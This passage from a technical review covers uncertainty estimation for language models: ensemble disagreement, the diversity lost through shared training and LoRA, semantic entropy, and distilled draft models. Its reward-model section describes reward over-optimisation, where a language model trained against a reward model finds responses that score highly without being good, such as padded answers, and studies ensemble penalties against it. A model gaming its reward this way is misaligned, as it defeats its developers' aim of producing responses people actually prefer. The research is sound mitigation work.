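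Disagreement can still rank individual predictions usefully. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested how well different scores predicted the error at each point in the text, using a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the truth. For the largest models in four public families, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variance in the error, compared with 10% to 27% for the entropy of a single model. In their own small character-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. Disagreement was also often several times higher on chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes in text notation and formal mathematics than on web text, as one would want on less familiar material.

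Measuring this disagreement requires training the model several times. On the same total budget, most ensembles still predicted ordinary text worse than a single larger model. The fitted laws predict that two-model ensembles will eventually predict better than a single model, but for the Pythia family with a fixed amount of training data, this would happen only at between 3 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion weights per member.

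### What shared training costs

Members can share most of their training and separate only near the end. To see how much diversity this loses, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues branched their character-level models at different points in training and gave each branch the remaining data in a different order. If the members share a fraction $s$ of the training run, the fraction of the spread lost is approximately

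$$0.86\, s^{0.45} .$$

Sharing half of the training run loses about 63% of the spread between independent models, and sharing 90% loses about 82%. The fit covers models of up to 170 million weights, with one parent model per size, so it may not hold for much larger ones.

LoRA did even worse. Pairs that trained all their weights from a checkpoint 62.5% of the way through the run kept only about 25% to 38% of the spread between independently trained models. Pairs of LoRA adapters trained from the same checkpoint had two to four times less spread than that, which would leave them with perhaps 6% to 19% of the independent spread. If independent ensembles reveal about a tenth of the avoidable error, a LoRA ensemble would reveal 1% or 2% of it.

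These adapters continued the original pretraining rather than learning a new task, for which the fine-tuning data might leave more uncertainty. In 2026, Mühlematter and colleagues reported good diversity and calibration for LoRA ensembles in classification, but they compared them with other fine-tuned models that shared a backbone, not with separately pretrained models. Both findings can be true, because a Bayesian adapter can clearly improve on a single fine-tuned model and still miss nearly everything that separately trained models would disagree about.

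Rewarding disagreement directly did not solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a bonus for differing from the parent model, the spread among members rose by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7, but the average member got worse by an amount equal to 93% to 106% of the added spread. The combined prediction hardly improved, so most of the new disagreement came from worse predictions rather than from alternatives that the data had left open.

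### Reward models

Uncertainty has a more specific use in alignment training, where developers adjust a language model to produce the responses people prefer. They first train a **reward model** on human comparisons between pairs of responses, then train the language model to score well on it. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the optimisation can, if it goes far enough, find responses that score highly without being good, a failure known as over-optimisation. These responses tend to be unlike those that people compared, so an uncertainty estimate that rises on unfamiliar inputs could help detect them.

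Gleave and Irving tested this hope in 2022 with ensembles of reward models for language tasks. The members started from one pretrained model but had different random starting weights in the final layer and trained on different resamples of the data. Their averaged predictions were well calibrated, but their disagreement was only weakly correlated with the error. Using disagreement to choose new comparisons for people to label was no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and suggested that developers might have to pretrain several. The branching experiments later also suggested this.

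Later work found that even this limited disagreement can help. In 2023 Coste and colleagues optimised language models against ensembles of reward models using two cautious rules. One rule takes the lowest score in the ensemble, and the other takes the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another 4.5, 3.0 and 0. The second response has the higher average, 2.5 to 2.0, but the first ranks higher by lowest score, 1.9 to 0. Both rules reduced over-optimisation, and they nearly eliminated it when the system picked the highest-scoring of many sampled responses. In 2024 Yang and colleagues, who devised Laplace-LoRA, applied it to reward models and found that penalising uncertain rewards also reduced over-optimisation in this best-of-many setting.

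Eisenstein and colleagues then compared two kinds of ensemble in late 2023. Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining runs were less prone to over-optimisation than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning, as Gleave and Irving had predicted. Neither kind eliminated over-optimisation, because the members often shared the same mistakes. If all three reward models have learned to favour long answers, a padded response may score 4.1, 4.0 and 3.9, and both cautious rules will prefer it. Such shared errors matter more under optimisation than in an ordinary test, because the language model moves towards responses that the penalty misses.

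The reward-model results therefore support a modest use of disagreement between models, to discourage responses that only some of them score highly. They do not justify removing other limits on the optimisation, such as a penalty for moving far from the original language model.

### Open-ended text

Multiple-choice answering and reward scoring each require one prediction per input. Most people use language models to write paragraphs, where it is less clear what weight uncertainty should measure. Duffield and colleagues argue that separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty matters most in open-ended text, because many different words can be right. A model may be uncertain whether to write "big" or "large" without lacking any knowledge, and they count this uncertainty as aleatoric.

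The separation is less clean in practice. If one sampled network gives more probability to "big" and another to "large", the standard formula counts the difference as epistemic, although they agree on the facts. Averaging over tokens can cause the opposite error by hiding a factual disagreement. Suppose two networks give 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 for the token that decides a date, and agree on the other 99 tokens of the answer. Their disagreement is 0.53 bits at that token but averages only 0.005 bits over the answer.

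Some researchers avoid distributions over weights. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, samples several answers from a single model, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups. It handles synonyms well but fails when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Whether a weight posterior adds anything depends on how often other plausible networks would disagree in those cases, and the small visible shares suggest that networks of the same kind will often repeat the wrong answer.

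Sommer and Rügamer, who advocate sampling, advise against testing Bayesian methods on "billion-scale models where only crude approximations are feasible". They recommend networks with hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of sampled weights, including LoRA adapters for language models. The Llama 3 experiment is well above that range, and 97% of the model's weights stayed fixed.

Others look for estimates that need less computation. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, start from the small "draft" models that some systems already run to speed up a large model. The drafts propose the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Park and colleagues train several drafts to imitate the large model, each on a different part of the data so that they stay diverse, and use their predictions $q_k$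 in place of posterior samples. With $p_T$ for the large model's posterior average and $\bar q$ for the average of the drafts, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, p_T) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(q_k \,\|\, \bar q)}_{\text{disagreement among drafts}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p_T)}_{\text{mismatch with the large model}} .$$

Because $p_T$ is not directly available, the method trains another model to approximate it by imitating many randomly perturbed copies of the large model. This reduced the error in estimating epistemic uncertainty by up to 37% compared with the baselines on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using an 8-billion-weight Llama model and 3-billion-weight draft models. The method detected wrong answers about as well as TokUR, which runs the large model repeatedly with random changes to low-rank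 weights.

The reference behind the 37% is weaker than the term "posterior" suggests, because Park and colleagues created it by adding low-rank Gaussian noise to the large model's weights, in groups of three perturbed copies. Matching that reference shows that small models can reproduce the effect of the noise with little compute, but not that the noise has the width or shape that the training data would justify. Copies of one model made this way are also likely to have the same blind spots as a LoRA ensemble.

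The mismatch term can also be large when only the drafts are uncertain. Suppose every perturbed copy of the large model gives the right next token a probability of 0.99, while two drafts both split their probability evenly between it and one wrong token. The large model's epistemic uncertainty is zero and the drafts' predictions match, but the mismatch term is 2.3 bits. An alarm based on the sum would flag problems that are hard only for the small models. That may be acceptable where a false alarm leads only to one extra check, and the comparison with TokUR suggests that the score is still useful for finding wrong answers.
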